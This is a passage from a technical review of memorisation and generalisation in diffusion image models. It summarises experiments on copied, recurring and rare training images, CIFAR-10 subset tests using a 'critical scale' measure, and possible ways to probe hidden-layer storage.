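*Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* (2026) reports that it was hard to find a setup that first produced good images and then memorised training examples within a manageable training time. It conjectures that in most practical cases, training ends long before memorisation begins.

### Images that recur without being copies

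In *Memorization to Generalization*, Pham, Raya and colleagues (2025) trained diffusion models on four image collections, using 38 training-set sizes for each, and had each model generate four times as many images as it had been trained on. Some generated images closely matched a training image, and some were unique. Others matched no training image but recurred almost exactly among the generated ones, such as a shirt with one sleeve from a model whose training shirts had two sleeves or none.

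As the training set grew, the model generated fewer copies of training images and more unique images. New images that the model generated repeatedly were most common at the transition between the two. When the researchers added noise to one of these recurring images, the model could often restore it. Pham and colleagues compare these images to the unwanted stable states of an overloaded Hopfield network. The comparison with the toy model's disordered middle range is looser, because nobody has shown that its hidden vectors there correspond to recurring outputs.

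In *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (Pham, 2026), wider networks switched from memorising to generalising at larger training sets. A limit on capacity would have this effect, but so would a difference in how soon networks start to copy. Bonnaire and colleagues found that copying begins after a time proportional to the size of the training set divided by the width of the network. If training always stops after the same number of updates, a network twice as wide will therefore start to copy from a set twice as large, even if neither network is close to its capacity.

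### The same hundred images in larger training sets

All these experiments compare models trained on different images, so they don't show what happens to a particular image when the rest of the training set changes. *From Modes to Memories* (López Amado, Fumero and Locatello, 2026) tested this with nested subsets of CIFAR-10. Every subset contained the same 100 images, and the largest had 50,000.

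To measure how firmly a model retained an image, they fixed a noise level σ, ran the denoiser on the image, fed the output back in, and repeated this many times. The image's critical scale is the highest σ at which the result stays close to the original. They also calculated the critical scale for an ideal denoiser that had stored its training set exactly.

| Training images | Copies among generated images | Median critical scale of the 100 shared images | Same measure with exact storage |
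|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | More than half | 4.67 | 7.84 |
| 2,000 | 4 in 50,000 | 0.24 | 6.11 |
| 50,000 | None found | 0.056 | 4.93 |

Adding other images made the network retain the original hundred far less firmly. The added images lowered the critical scale by a factor of 83 in the trained networks, but would have lowered it by a factor of only 1.6 with exact storage. So the change came mainly from what the network learned, not from crowding between the images. However, every set had the same number of updates, so the original hundred received many more passes in the smaller sets.

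As the training set grew, copying declined sooner than retention. With 2,000 training images, copies had almost disappeared from the output, but the critical scale still distinguished training images from new ones with an AUROC of 0.897. With 50,000 images, the two groups' scores were practically the same.

### Rare images and near-duplicates

López Amado and colleagues also ran a controlled test of whether networks store odd examples more readily. They trained two models on the same 10,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, plus a different set of extra images for each model. Each extra image appeared between 1 and 32 times in the training set. They could therefore compare a model that had trained on a given extra image with one that had not, a control that the MNIST experiment lacked.

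The extra images were ordinary photographs, photographed house numbers and coloured handwritten digits. Whatever the type, a model typically had to be trained on about eight copies of an extra image before that image appeared among 100,000 generated ones. The critical scale rose above its normal range at eight copies for ordinary photographs, four for house numbers and one for digits, which were the least like the other training images. For digits with a single copy, the median critical scale was three times as high in the model trained on them as in the other model, compared with 1.02 times as high for ordinary photographs with a single copy.

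A network can retain an unusual image that appears only once in the training set, as Olah suspected of the unusual digits. Whether an image counts as isolated depends on the other images drawn for the training set, as in the theorem of Zhang and colleagues.

*Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples* (2026) instead reports that diffusion models are more likely to memorise typical images. The two findings may differ because retaining an image is not the same as generating it. López Amado and colleagues argue that a network can retain an isolated image without generating it, because the generator rarely arrives near it. The generator often arrives near a typical image, so it could copy that image more often even if the network retains it less firmly.

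López Amado and colleagues examined a publicly released CIFAR-10 model and found that the training images it reproduced belonged to clusters of near-duplicates. But the critical scales of these images were no higher than those of images outside the training set. In a separate model, by contrast, eight exact copies raised the median critical scale from 0.14 to 1.04.

An image that looks like a copy may therefore come from what several similar images share, rather than from one stored image. The shared directions that Zhang and colleagues derived for tight clusters would have this effect. However, the evidence on near-duplicates is only a short observation about one model, and nobody has yet varied how similar the images in a cluster are.

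### Directions in image space and in hidden space

The experiments on subsets do not show how hidden units represent an individual training image. Counting copies, comparing two models' outputs and calculating a language model's bits per parameter all measure only behaviour. The critical scale reveals more, but it also treats the network as a function from one image to another.

Pham and colleagues measured how the denoiser's output changes when its input moves slightly in different directions. There tended to be more directions in which the output changed little around copied images than around unique ones, although the difference was not clear at every training-set size. These are directions in the space of images, so they do not show whether the network uses one hidden unit per example or stores many examples in superposition, since either could produce the same response.

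Olah's score and the uneven-activation detector of Zhang and colleagues use hidden activations. But the detector summarises a whole layer in one number and does not identify a direction for any particular image.

The paired models of López Amado and colleagues would allow a more direct test. One could calculate the leverage of each extra image in a hidden layer of both models, applying the correction when the image was not in that model's training set. If the network gives a rare image its own direction, the image's leverage should be clearly higher in the model trained on it. A negative result would not rule out storage in superposition, because an example that shares its directions with many other stored examples can have low leverage.
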